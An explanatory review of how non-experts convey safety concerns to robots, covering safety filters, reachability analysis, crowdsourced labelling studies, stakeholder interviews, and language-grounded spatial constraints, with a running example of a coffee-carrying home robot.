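# How people tell robots what is unsafe: rules, demonstrations, corrections, questions and trust

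## How a robot represents danger, and how a person can change that

Robots increasingly work outside factories, in homes, hospitals, warehouses and streets that their designers have never seen. Designers can build in some protection, such as a floor plan with the walls marked or a limit on how hard an arm may push. But they cannot list every wet floor, frail hand or closed road a robot will meet, and the person standing beside it will often notice the danger first. Researchers in several areas are therefore looking for ways to let people with no training in robotics get a robot to avoid something. These methods do not necessarily make the robot safer, because one that replies "understood" may leave people feeling safer while it causes as much harm as before.

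Suppose a home robot is carrying a cup of hot coffee from the kitchen to someone on the sofa. A child is playing on the floor near the route, and the shortest path crosses a pale rug that the owner wants to keep clean. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scene, in which a robot carries a hot drink past a person or a dog. The robot must not spill on anyone, which is easy to state, but a moved chair, a slippery floor or a new order that arrives while it still holds the cup could each cause a spill. The rug poses a different difficulty because coffee on it hurts nobody, a visitor might not care, and the robot's makers could not have known about it. Both the child and the rug still raise a safety concern, meaning something that a person wants the robot to avoid because it could cause harm, and that nobody has yet put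 in a form the robot can use.

### The failure set and the safety filter

Robot control starts from the state, a list of numbers that describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment, such as position, heading, speed and perhaps the tilt of the cup. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, defines the failure set as the states that the robot must never enter. For the coffee robot, these would include every state in which its body overlaps a wall or touches the child, or the cup tips far enough to spill. A constraint is a safety concern in a form that the robot can check, such as a region to avoid or a speed limit while the cup is full. The safety model is the robot's full representation of which states and actions are unsafe, and a new constraint changes it.

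It is not enough to be outside the failure set right now. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has hit nothing yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The coffee robot is in the same trouble if it is half a metre from the child and needs a metre to stop. What matters is whether the robot can still keep clear of the failure set at all future times, and the states from which it can do so make up a safe set. (Reachability analysis and control barrier functions are two of the methods that engineers use to find one.)

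The controller that pursues the task, and that may ignore safety, is the nominal policy. Here it steers for the sofa by the shortest route. A safety filter sits between the nominal policy and the motors, lets actions through while they are harmless, and replaces them when they would lead to a violation. Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, write the filter as a rule of this form:

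$$
\text{action}(s) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{task}}(s) & \text{if the state } s \text{ is in the safe set} \\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

Here $\pi_{\text{task}}$ is the nominal policy and $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is a backup that brakes or turns away. The review by Hsu and colleagues and *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describe other versions that test the state the proposed action would lead to in one step, so the backup takes over before the robot leaves the safe set. Santos and colleagues test the present state but leave a small margin inside the boundary to allow for delays.

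An engineer can design such a filter without knowing the task, and can design the nominal policy without worrying about safety. That makes the filter a natural place to put a person's concern. Once the rug is in the failure set, the filter keeps the robot off it whether the robot is fetching coffee or the post, but also when the owner wants the rug vacuumed. Hsu and colleagues note that a guarantee covers only a specified class of failures under stated conditions, so it doesn't cover a stain that nobody specified.

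Constraints also limit where a robot can move. A robot that never moves hits nothing, but it is no use to its owner. Hsu and colleagues recall driverless prototypes that could not find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. A safety model is over-conservative if it treats safe states as unsafe, so that the robot stops or detours unnecessarily. If an owner closes off half the living room to protect one rug, the model will be over-conservative, and the robot may be unable to deliver coffee.

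### Why a map of obstacles cannot contain the rug

A mobile robot can get its first failure set from a map. Mapping software uses camera and depth readings to locate solid objects, and the space they occupy becomes the failure set. A rug lies flat, so the map marks it as free floor. A finer scan might detect the rug's edge, but it could not show that this owner wants the robot to avoid the rug and doesn't mind it crossing the doormat.

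Santos and colleagues tried this in a simulated hallway with an expensive rug in the middle. A robot whose safety filter covered only mapped obstacles drove over the rug on its way to the goal. The filter was working, and its backup was in control for about 12% of the run, but the filter did not keep the robot off the rug because its failure set did not include the rug.

Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*. Their hazards included a line of traffic cones that closes off an area, where no single cone blocks the way, and the space around a forklift that may move without warning. A filter that only avoids obstacles prevented none of the 30 unsafe runs in simulation and none of the 15 on a real four-legged robot, although it let the robot complete every harmless task. This result is partly due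 to the test design, because the researchers chose hazards for which avoiding obstacles is not enough. It still shows that a filter can work exactly as designed and give no protection against this kind of danger.

A semantic constraint depends on what a thing is or what it means to someone. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) gives the example of a robot holding a cup of water above a laptop, which most people would object to even though the cup doesn't touch the laptop. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, and they consider it infeasible to list all such constraints in advance. They also argue that physical and semantic safety can't be cleanly separated, which seems right. Any map would mark a child in the living room as an obstacle, but it would not show that holding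 hot coffee above the child is worse than holding cold water above a chair.

Much recent work fills this gap with two kinds of model. A large language model is trained on a great deal of text to predict how text continues, and a robot can use one to turn a sentence such as "keep off the good rug" into a rule or a plan. A vision-language model also takes in images, so it can mark which part of the camera picture "good rug" refers to.

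### What a person can do

Speech needs the least preparation. The owner can state the concern, a reason and an exception in one sentence, but all three can be vague.

In a demonstration, a person shows the robot how to act, or which states are safe and which are not. Demonstrations suit concerns that are hard to put into numbers. For example, most parents could show a robot how close is too close to their child, even though few could give the distance in centimetres.

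A correction is feedback that a person gives during or after a robot's action to change what it does next. A physical correction is a push on the robot's arm. The push comes at the right moment and in the right place, but the robot can't tell from the push alone whether the problem was the child, the rug or the angle of the cup.

A robot can ask a clarifying question before acting when an instruction is ambiguous or may be unsafe. Because the robot starts the exchange, the person only has to answer, which helps when they had not thought of the danger.

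The last method is the stop button. It needs no interpretation and works in a hurry, but it gives the robot no information about what was wrong, so the robot may do the same thing again. Stopping can also be unsafe. Tsai and colleagues cite a test with a fixed robot arm that carried water. When the controller ignored the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller allowed for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees. A parent who hits the button as the coffee passes the child could therefore cause the spill they feared. A robot on two legs can also fall over, and *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) studies the states from which a humanoid can safely make an emergency stop.

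Tsai and colleagues argue that a homeowner's restriction, a guest's request, a warning label and a model's own guess should not carry the same authority, even though all of them can reach the robot as language. If the owner has put the rug off limits, a guest who wants the coffee sooner should not be able to lift the ban by asking.

### Where a concern can get lost

Between the owner's worry about the rug and a robot that drives round it there are four steps.

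The first is *expression*, which requires a person to notice the danger and communicate it to the robot in some way. The owner may be upstairs, or may never have thought to mention the rug.

In the next step, *interpretation*, the robot turns what the person said or did into a constraint. "Careful with the rug" could mean never drive on it, drive on it slowly, or stay off it only while carrying coffee.

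The robot must then link the words of the concern to objects and places it perceives, which is called *grounding*. Even if it has settled on the right rule, it may apply that rule to the wrong rug, or to a patch of floor half a metre too far to the left.

*Enforcement*, the last step, is the one the filter performs. It fails if the filter acts too late or if the backup action itself causes harm, as with the spilled water.

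Later steps in this sequence don't correct an earlier error. If the wrong patch of floor is marked as unsafe, even a perfect filter will keep the robot out of the wrong place. Tsai and colleagues describe a similar chain of six links, from the task objective to the physical outcome, and stress that success at one link does not mean success at the next. Their chain starts after somebody has specified the requirement, but when a concern comes from a bystander, specifying the requirement is already part of the problem.

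A system built by Ravichandran and colleagues provides some evidence of where errors arise. A vision-language model infers constraints from the camera picture, a second model locates them in the scene, and a filter enforces them. On the real robot, the system succeeded in 86.6% of 30 runs. In one failed run, the vision-language model wrote an overly strict rule that blocked a safe path. The other failures came from misplaced constraints or misdetected objects, and none came from the filter. In simulation, the researchers also supplied the correct constraints in plain language, which largely removed the need for interpretation, and one run in 60 still failed at the step of locating them in the scene.

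The robot in these tests moved along the ground and could always obey a command to stand still, so the filter never ran out of safe actions. A robot carrying a full cup is not guaranteed to have a safe action, so the tests do not show that enforcement is a solved problem. They also do not measure expression, because no person stated a concern in them.

### What counts as evidence

Claims that an interaction made a robot safer rest on very different kinds of observation. Four levels are worth keeping apart, with the weakest first:

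1. The robot understood the concern. Asked about the rug, it gives the right answer, or it produces the right constraint.
2. It complied in trials. In a set of test runs it stayed off the rug.
3. People felt safer. Those who lived or worked near it gave higher ratings of perceived safety, which is how safe people say they feel, as distinct from how often the robot causes harm.
4. Harm fell in use. Over months of ordinary service there were fewer burns and stains than there would have been otherwise.

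The drop from the first level to the second can be large. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) asked nine language models to judge whether single household actions were safe, and then to plan whole tasks in scenes with about twelve hazards each. Gemini-3-pro flagged 99.2% of the unsafe actions but completed only 78.19% of the tasks safely, and the other eight models stayed below 65%. Some drop is expected because each task has many hazards. A model that catches each of twelve hazards with probability 0.992, independently, catches all twelve about 91% of the time. The rest presumably comes from plans that failed for ordinary reasons, and from hazards that a model can identify when asked but misses while planning a task. Gemini-3-pro also labelled more than a fifth of the safe actions unsafe, so part of its high score on unsafe actions reflects general caution. The tests used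 a text simulator that described every object correctly. Newer models may well score higher, but a physical robot would add errors in grounding and enforcement.

People may still feel unsafe around a robot that complies with its constraints. Sinha and colleagues note that a robot can feel unsafe even if it never causes harm, for instance because its user cannot predict what it will do. In *Integrating Perceptions* (2025), participants who found the robot calmer and more predictable also felt safer. In *Safe Spot* (2024), a study with a four-legged robot, some participants lost confidence after it moved suddenly or seemed to stumble. The coffee robot could alarm the household with jerky turns even if it kept to every constraint.

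The third level measures people rather than the robot. It ranks above compliance in that it requires people who have actually been near the machine, but it can be worse evidence about harm. *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (2026) compared meetings with a large factory vehicle in reality and in virtual reality. Three of the ten participants felt less safe in the virtual version, although they knew that nothing there could hurt them. The sample is tiny, but it is enough to show that people can feel less safe when the danger has not increased. Ratings can also differ from behaviour. In *Safe Spot*, people who had met the type of robot being studied in person rated it slightly less safe than people who knew it only from videos (3.3 against 3.5), yet the study found no evidence that prior experience affected how much room they left it. A household that feels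 safer may also stop watching the robot, which is reliance, and overtrust if the robot's performance does not warrant it.

Only the fourth level answers the question directly, and it is hard to reach. Laboratories measure stand-ins such as force, temperature or liquid spilled, and Tsai and colleagues warn against presenting these as direct evidence about human injury. Serious harm is also rare, so a short record without harm is weak evidence of safety. If the coffee robot makes 300 deliveries without burning anyone, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its burn rate is below about one in a hundred deliveries. To show that the owner's instructions made the difference, someone would also have to count the burns and stains from a comparable robot whose owner had given it no instructions.

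## Asking ordinary people what counts as unsafe

One way to find out what a robot should avoid is to ask people outside the field what they consider unsafe. How well this works depends a good deal on the form of the question.

Mandel, Best and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Keep It Safe*, tried several forms on paid workers. Their system was Riddle Books, an online game that teaches primary-school children to solve maths word problems by drawing diagrams. Children who are stuck can press a button for a hint. Education experts had written about 100 hints, each for one diagram, and the researchers wanted software to reuse them across the game's 540 or so situations. But a hint that helps with one diagram can be false or misleading with another, so an unsafe action in this study is a hint that would mislead a child. This harm is much milder than a burn, but the problem has the same structure as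 the coffee robot's, since an action can be fine in some states and harmful in others.

Let $C(s,a)$ be true if action $a$ is safe in state $s$. The researchers used people's answers to build an approximation, $\hat{C}(s,a)$, and the software may take only those actions for which $\hat{C}$ is true. They judged the answers mainly by precision:

$$
\text{precision} = \frac{\text{state-action pairs marked safe that really are safe}}{\text{all state-action pairs marked safe}}
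$$

Precision, the main measure used by Mandel and colleagues, falls when a worker approves an unsafe action but not when they reject a safe one. An over-conservative set of constraints can therefore score very well, and a worker who rejects nearly everything can get a perfect score. Mandel and colleagues accept this because a wrong approval allows harm, and they use the number of approvals as a secondary measure.

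### One situation at a time

The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. In the simpler interface, each worker saw a child's diagram and a hint, and answered yes or no to whether the hint applied. The first author then checked the yes answers without knowing which design had produced them. The aim was to include people of varied backgrounds, but the paper reports no demographic details, so we don't know how varied these workers were.

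The baseline design had a short tutorial and one check question, which showed a hint with the diagram an expert had written it for. Workers who answered no to this question were excluded. Other designs added more teaching, or a "fake" hint that could not apply to any diagram, such as a message about how many questions the worker had left. The researchers also tried asking workers to type a reason, either for every answer or only when they said yes.

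| Experiment | Design | Approvals (workers) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | 37 (5) | 27% |
| 1 | More teaching | 28 (6) | 25% |
| 1 | Fake hint | 9 (6) | 61% |
| 2 | Fake hint | 23 (14) | 30% |
| 2 | Fake hint, reason for each yes | 15 (9) | 87% |
| 3 | Fake hint, reason for each yes | 11 (8) | 73% |
| 3 | Fake hint, reason for every answer | 37 (17) | 45% |
| 4 | Fake hint | 269 (26) | 24% |
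| 4 | General rules | 1,246 (7) | 41% |

In the baseline, nearly three in four approvals were wrong, and almost tripling the teaching made no difference. Asking for a reason only after a yes helped most. A worker in a hurry will find it easier to say no, which is the less dangerous error, and a careful worker has to think again before approving anything. Across the two experiments that used this design, about 21 of 26 approvals were correct (81%). This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny, and in experiment 3 the advantage over asking for a reason every time was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

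The fake-hint design scored 61%, 30% and 24% in three experiments, although it hardly changed. Mandel and colleagues suspect that automated accounts had begun to pose as workers by the last one. Whatever the cause, the scores differ so much that only comparisons within an experiment are very informative.

### Writing a rule instead

Judging every pair individually would take about 54,000 answers for this game. Mandel and colleagues therefore built a second interface, in which a worker sees one hint and writes a rule for all the situations where the hint applies. The rule starts with "The action applies to", and the worker completes it from menus, joining conditions with "and" or "or". A button shows examples that the current rule includes and excludes, so the worker can check the rule and change it.

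The researchers prove that these menus can express any logical combination of the properties on offer. But the game's menus offered only eight properties, so they cannot capture an important distinction that depends on some other property.

In experiment 4 the team spent about $109 on each interface. The rules had higher precision than the single judgments (41% against 24%, p = 0.02) and produced over four times as many approvals. If the checked samples are representative, the rules gave about 510 correct approvals and 735 wrong ones, against 65 and 204 for the single judgments. The rules therefore give an expert who will review the list more correct approvals per dollar, but they permit more unsafe actions if a robot acts on the list directly. Mandel and colleagues do not recommend using even their best results directly, and suggest that experts confirm the workers' constraints.

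The comparison warrants caution for two more reasons. All 1,246 approvals came from seven workers, so one bad rule could account for a large share of the errors, but the significance test treats each label as separate evidence. The single-judgment design in this experiment also did not ask for reasons, so it is unclear whether rules would beat the version that did.

### Ten situations and three people

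Suppose a robot is about to carry a cup of coffee across a living room at normal speed. Ana, Ben and Carla each label ten situations as safe or unsafe. Ana also writes a general rule that the robot must not drive within a metre of a child.

| | Situation | Labels | Ana's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody in the room | all safe | safe |
| 2 | Adult on the sofa, 2 m from the route | all safe | safe |
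| 3 | Child asleep in a cot, 0.5 m away | all safe | unsafe |
| 4 | Child drawing at a table, 3 m away | all safe | safe |
| 5 | Child playing on the floor, 0.5 m away | all unsafe | unsafe |
| 6 | Child running towards the robot, 3 m away | all unsafe | safe |
| 7 | Wet floor, nobody near | all unsafe | safe |
| 8 | Cup is empty, child 0.5 m away | all safe | unsafe |
| 9 | Dog asleep, 0.5 m away | Carla unsafe, others safe | safe |
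| 10 | Grandfather walking with a stick, 1 m away | Ben safe, others unsafe | safe |

Ana's labels contradict her rule in five of the ten situations. The rule forbids the situations with the cot and the empty cup, which she labelled safe, and allows those with the running child, the wet floor and the grandfather, which she labelled unsafe. This is because she was thinking of a child on the floor when she wrote the rule and the other situations did not occur to her, not because she has changed her mind.

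A wrong label affects only one situation. If Ben clicks "safe" for the wet floor by accident, the other two can outvote him. A mistake in a rule is repeated wherever the rule applies, so the robot will stop for the cot every evening. But the labels don't cover an eleventh situation, such as a child crawling across a wet floor. A person or a learning algorithm has to generalise from them, and can make the same kinds of mistake in doing so.

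*Morphology dictates a robot's ability to ground crowd-proposed language* (2017) gives an example of a rule that goes wrong. A robot breaks down a jammed door to fetch a book, and its owners penalise it for breaking doors. Later it meets another jammed door on the way to fetch life-saving medicine, and comes back without it. If the owners had only labelled the first event as bad, they would not have accidentally decided what the robot should do in the second.

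Labels also reveal disagreement. All three people might accept a rule such as "take care near anyone frail" and discover only at situation 10 that they interpret it differently. A majority vote would let the robot pass the dog but not the grandfather. If the robot needs all three to agree before proceeding, it will stop for both.

Neither procedure includes asking people why they disagree. Carla may know that the dog jumps up when it hears wheels, and if she told the others, they would probably change their labels. But suppose Ben is the grandfather. He may already understand the risk and accept it because otherwise the robot will stop every time he gets up. Collecting labels from more people would not settle that disagreement, and his label should arguably count for more than the others' because he is the one who might get burnt.

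### What researchers have done since

Mandel, Best and colleagues followed up *Let's Keep It Safe* with *Using the Crowd to Prevent Harmful AI Behavior* (2020), a study of what people mean when they call an action harmful. They might mean that it causes harm at once, or that it makes later harm unavoidable. For example, a car that brakes suddenly on a motorway may miss an obstacle but then be hit from behind whatever it does next. In experiments with a purpose-built game, participants tended to judge actions by their long-term outcome, even when the situation was uncertain and the harm would fall on somebody else.

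People's answers are more useful for building a safety filter because they take long-term harm into account. If people counted only immediate harm, their labels would describe the failure set, and engineers would still have to work out all of the safe set. But people can judge long-term safety only if they can predict what the machine will do, which is harder with a real robot than in a small game.

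More recently, researchers have put the same kind of question to AI models, as in the household tests by Farag and colleagues. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) does something similar with video, and one of its prompts lists being within 50 cm of "any object, human, or furniture" among the things to check. Using one distance for everything is convenient for a test, but most people probably wouldn't choose the same distance for their grandfather as for a chair.

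In some studies, people check labels rather than propose constraints. For *SafeStage* (2026), reviewers watched 240 simulated robot episodes and marked each as safe or unsafe against a written requirement. An automatic evaluator agreed with them closely, with 95.81% precision in identifying violations. People seem to be fairly consistent once somebody else has written down what counts as a violation. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) started with 1,697 annotated examples, of which 152 (9.0%) went back to experts because the reviewers disagreed with each other or agreed that the annotation was wrong. The team eventually removed 65. This makes sense for a benchmark, which needs one right answer per question, but a household that dropped its disputed cases would lose ones that matter to it, such as those involving the dog and the grandfather.

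### What people raise when asked openly

Yes-or-no questions cover only situations chosen in advance, but interviews can bring up others. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) studied a planned robot that would fetch nursing-home residents and walk with them to therapy. They recruited five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. The interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes and covered the robot's six tasks one at a time. People first answered open questions, then picked three cards per task from a set of 14 that named values such as safety and autonomy. The researchers also ran two focus groups and demonstrated a real robot in the one for residents.

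Every group worried that residents might fall on the way because they suddenly felt weak, or tripped over or bumped into something. One therapist wanted a robot that people could lean on, since residents often stop and say they feel dizzy. Residents wanted a robot overtaking them in the corridor to pass on their left, adjust its speed and give a signal, because a fright could be dangerous for someone unsteady.

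A robot could use some of these requests more easily than others. "Pass on the left" is almost a constraint already. Holding up a dizzy person is an ability, which a safety filter cannot supply by blocking actions. An engineer who asked people only what the robot should not do would miss this request.

The groups disagreed about the walk back. Some residents wanted to return to their rooms alone, one of them to avoid burdening the robot. One caregiver objected that some residents cannot judge the danger and that staff may not be able to find them afterwards, so "safety comes first". Both sides understood the situation, and their disagreement is like Ben's. Zhong and Schmiedel recommend looking for a design that protects residents without taking away their sense of independence, but they did not test one.

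Even if a household agrees on its priorities, a robot might not follow them. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten vision-language models on generated household scenes, such as a hallway with a puddle and a woman crying against the wall, where the robot could either mop up or comfort her. When told to prioritize a value that conflicted with their default preference, the models chose the wrong action about 80% of the time. Language models wrote the reactions of the people in these scenes, so the study is evidence of how models behave, not of what people want.

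At home, people raised concerns about smaller movements. For *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) interviewed four adults aged 70 or over about their daily routines, then again after showing them videos of a cabinet with motorised drawers and a cart that carries things. Participants often wanted the furniture to ask for confirmation before a drawer closed or the cart moved. One wanted to set the drawer speed so that it wouldn't startle them, and another wanted the cart to announce where it was going. But all four liked the idea of the cart coming by itself when their hands were full. A study of four people watching videos can't show how common these wishes are, or whether the participants would still want to confirm every drawer after a month.

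Some of what people call unsafe has no obvious place in a failure set. For *Who Owns the Robot?*, Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025) held workshops on robots that coach people in wellbeing. The participants were six visitors to a science festival, 12 attendees of a conference for women in computer science and four academics in the history and philosophy of science. They filled in a worksheet on six issues, including physical safety. They mentioned that a robot might fall off a table, or that an angry user might hit it and get hurt, but they said more about emotional harm, such as a child becoming attached to a machine that cannot return the affection. A robot has no way to measure attachment comparable to the way it measures its distance from a child. Participants also asked how anyone would know that the robot was safe, and called for testing on a wide range of people.

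### Preferences inside an instruction

People do not always separate a safety concern from the task they want done. In *Distill*, Li and Porfirio (2026) studied how to recover what someone really wants from an instruction to a hospital robot. A user first describes the task in ordinary words, then as a series of steps. Software removes steps it classifies as redundant, such as going to a room before delivering something there, and the user can put any of them back. The user then marks where only the result matters and which steps can happen in any order.

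The researchers recruited 61 people online and gave 30 of them two goals to pass on to the robot, in no particular order: a patient must have ibuprofen and a doctor must have an X-ray file. The other 31 chose their own task. The software cut the average list for the assigned task from 9.5 steps to 4.5, and 21 of the 28 people with usable data ended up with instructions that achieved both goals.

Some participants kept to their own preferences even though the study had told them what to want. One put the medicine first because a patient's medication seemed more essential than a file. Another insisted on an exact procedure, saying that people often make mistakes and a robot would make more. The evidence comes from optional comments by only 24 people, so it shows that such preferences exist but not how common they are. In the group that chose its own tasks, one person wanted medication to go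 to the doctor rather than straight to the patient, to avoid liability.

That last preference is close to a safety concern, though it looks like a detail of the route. The coffee robot's owner might likewise add a stop in the hallway to keep the robot off the rug. Software that finds the shortest route to the sofa would probably treat the stop as redundant. Of the people who chose their own task, 40% put back at least one step that the software had removed. Some of those steps may have been habit, but an interface that did not let people restore them could delete a precaution without anyone noticing.

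### Can people name a hazard in advance?

A natural objection is that people cannot list hazards before they meet them. Ana forgot the wet floor and would presumably forget it again if given a blank sheet of paper. The usual reply is that people do much better with an example or a familiar setting in front of them.

The interviews partly support this reply. Zhong and Schmiedel went through the robot's job task by task, and the worries concerned particular moments, such as falling on the walk to therapy or being frightened when the robot overtakes. The four people whom Lee and colleagues interviewed first talked about lost items, medicines and heavy bags. They asked for confirmation and adjustable speed after they had seen the furniture move. The questions also changed between the two rounds, so the videos may not fully explain the difference. Neither study asked a comparable group to list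 hazards unaided, which would test the reply directly.

Mandel and colleagues' results suggest that showing people an example is not always enough for them to notice a problem. Their workers had the situation on the screen and still approved many hints that did not fit it. People also need a reason to look carefully, which the typed explanations seem to have given them. Other hazards are hard to see. The *SafeStage* team warns that reviewers watching video can miss brief contacts and clearances that are slightly too small.

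Random examples are also likely to miss rare hazards. If one situation in 200 is dangerous, a person who judges seven random examples has about a 3% chance of seeing a dangerous one, and would have to judge about 600 to have a 95% chance. Designers can pick the examples by hand to avoid this, but then people see only hazards that the designers had already thought of.

A more promising approach is to let people write a rule and then show them examples of situations it includes and excludes, as the menu interface did. Ana would see the running child among the situations her rule permits and could correct the rule, without having to think of the child herself. Distances may still be easier to demonstrate than to choose from a menu, and someone has to make sure the examples include the running child.

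## Spoken warnings turned into limits on where a robot may go

After a household settles on a rule, it still has to give that rule to the robot, often while the robot is moving. The obvious way is to say it aloud. Santos and colleagues built a system that accepts a sentence such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape" during a run and updates both the failure set and the safety filter to match.

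### From a sentence to a patch of floor

The robot's camera records colour and depth, the distance to whatever each pixel shows. OWLv2, a vision-language model that finds objects from descriptions in ordinary words, receives the current picture and everything the person has asked for so far, and draws a rectangle around the tape. Software uses the depth readings to locate the rectangle's pixels in the room, then adds the patch of floor they cover to the failure set, which already contains the walls and furniture. The software ignores pixels beyond a set distance from the robot, because a rectangle around a distant object also includes free floor.

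A rectangle is a crude outline, so some free floor becomes off limits too. A round rug, for example, looks like an ellipse to the camera and fills about 79% of the rectangle around it. Santos and colleagues suggest tighter outlines as future work.

The update rule also only adds to the failure set, so the patch stays off limits after somebody has taken the tape down, and so does any patch the model marked by mistake. Tsai and colleagues would keep a restriction in force until a new observation, a valid confirmation or a trusted physical model shows that the danger has gone. In their example, a robot's task record lists a paint-stained cloth as cleaned, but an interruption may have left paint in the folds. "The floor is dry now" would presumably count as confirmation if it came from somebody who had checked.

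### The states from which it is too late

The filter also needs the safe set, which Santos and colleagues find using reachability analysis. This method works backwards from the failure set to find every state from which the robot can no longer avoid entering that set.

Suppose the coffee robot is driving straight at the rug at 1 m/s. To keep the coffee in the cup, it brakes gently, losing 0.5 m/s every second, so it needs 1 m to stop.

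Let $g(s)$ be the robot's margin in state $s$, which is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it. Here the margin is the distance to the edge of the rug. The value function $V$ is the smallest margin the robot will ever have from now on, if it drives as well as it can:

$$
V(s) = \max_{\text{ways of driving}} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; g(s_t)
$$

At 3 m from the rug, the robot can stop with 2 m to spare, so $V = 2$. At half a metre, even the best braking takes it half a metre onto the rug, so $V = -0.5$. A violation is unavoidable from any state with a negative value, and engineers call the set of these states the backward reachable tube. Santos and colleagues also allow for disturbances such as wheel slip, and assume that these push the robot in the worst possible direction at each moment.

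A computer can find $V$ by dividing the possible positions and headings into a grid. It starts with $V = g$ in every cell and then repeats one update until the numbers stop changing:

$$
V(s) \leftarrow \min\Big\{\, g(s),\; \max_{a} V(s') \Big\}
$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. A state is only as good as its own margin or the best state the robot can get to next, whichever is worse. With each pass the bad news spreads one step further from the rug. (Santos and colleagues solve a continuous-time version of this.) Once $V$ is known, the filter's backup action in any state is the one that leads to the highest value.

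With a hundred steps in each of two directions and a hundred headings, the grid has a million cells, and the computer has to go over them many times. Walls don't move, so engineers can usually do this before the robot sets off, but they can't for a rug that the owner mentions halfway through a delivery. Santos and colleagues therefore start from the previous $V$ instead of from $g$. Most of the room is nowhere near the rug, so most values are already right and the computer has far fewer to change.

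The guarantee holds only if the model of the robot's motion is accurate and the update finishes in time, and it covers only the area that the vision-language model marked. Santos and colleagues say future work should measure how reliable the vision-language model's output is.

### Four robots and two rooms

In the hallway test, a filter that accounted only for mapped obstacles let the robot drive over the rug. That test was part of a larger comparison by Santos and colleagues, who simulated two homes, the second with a floor mat and weights in the corner of a living room. They varied whether the robot was given the spoken constraint and whether it had a safety filter.

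| What the robot knew | Filter | Home gym | Hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map only | no | entered the workout area | drove over the rug |
| Map only | yes | entered the workout area | drove over the rug |
| Map and sentence | no | collided | drove over the rug |
| Map and sentence | yes | obeyed | obeyed |

The third robot had the information and broke the rule anyway. Its planner samples many possible movements and favours those with the best scores, with a large penalty for any that enter a forbidden patch. In the hallway the robot slowed down, found no way round and then drove on towards the goal. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) reports a similar weakness in newer models that turn camera pictures and instructions directly into arm movements, where adding a safety rule to the instruction can have little effect on what the arm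 does. Both findings are reasons to enforce a spoken constraint in a separate layer.

The fourth robot, which obeyed the warnings, did about 15% worse than the first in the gym and 20% worse in the hallway on a measure based on its average distance from the goal during the run. Its filter was in control for 24% of the run in the gym and 62% in the hallway. The results are one outcome per room from a fixed start to a fixed goal, so they show that the method can work but give little evidence of how often it does.

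The hardware test used LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 0.5 m/s, and an area closed off with caution tape. Given only the map, the robot drove through the tape and reached the goal in 17.6 seconds. With the sentence and the filter, it went round the tape and took 26.2 seconds. With the sentence but no filter, it planned a route round the tape but hit a physical obstacle. Santos and colleagues also showed the robot avoiding a coffee spill, but reported no measurements.

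### What the choice of words changes

People describe the same place in different ways. Santos and colleagues tried four descriptions in each home and compared the area the robot inferred with the true area. In the gym, "floormat and weights" gave an area 0.83 times the true size, while "exercise station" gave one 4.04 times the true size, covering most of the room. In the hallway, "carpet", "rug", "expensive rug" and "rug in the hallway" all gave areas close to the true size.

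This is probably because a rug is one object with a clear edge, while an exercise station is a collection of things whose boundary people may draw differently. A person who says "exercise station" may mean the whole corner. The robot's boundary could easily differ from the one the owner meant, with no sign of the mismatch until the robot won't cross the living room.

A patch of the right size may still be in the wrong place, so the researchers also measured overlap. They divided the area that the inferred and true patches share by the area that the two cover together. A perfect match scores 1. A patch 4.04 times the true size can score at most 0.25, even if it covers the whole workout area. Overlap scores were fairly low in both rooms, mainly because the software ignores distant pixels and leaves out the far end of the rug. Santos and colleagues found that this did little harm in practice,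 since the robot fills in the rest as it gets closer. That seems plausible for a slow robot but less so for one that needs several metres to react.

### How early a warning has to come

In another test in the home gym, the robot received the warning after 6, 9 or 12 seconds of driving. With the filter, it avoided the mat when warned at 6 or 9 seconds. The 12-second warning came too late for it to stay off the mat completely, and the filter could only take it out of the forbidden area as fast as possible. Without the filter, the robot failed even with the 9-second warning, because it slowed down but could not turn fast enough.

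The delay comes from recomputing the value function, which took 3 seconds in this test. Until that finishes, the old filter is still in charge, and in the old filter the mat is ordinary floor. A robot moving at 1 m/s covers 3 m in that time. In general the distance it needs is

$$
\text{warning distance} = \text{speed} \times \text{delay} + \text{stopping distance}
$$

The coffee robot needs another metre to stop, so if the owner takes two seconds to say the sentence, it travels 6 m in total, which is longer than many living rooms. At half the speed, the distance it covers before braking falls from 5 m to 2.5 m, and the braking distance falls from 1 m to 0.25 m because it depends on the square of the speed. A robot that slowed down as soon as somebody started speaking would therefore stop in a much shorter distance, but it would have to recognise which remarks were warnings or slow down for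 every conversation.

Unlike a real robot, the simulated one could change speed instantly, so it had no stopping distance in this test. It also could never go below 0.1 m/s, whereas the hardware version could stand still, so the simulated robot had to turn away from the mat instead of waiting in front of it.

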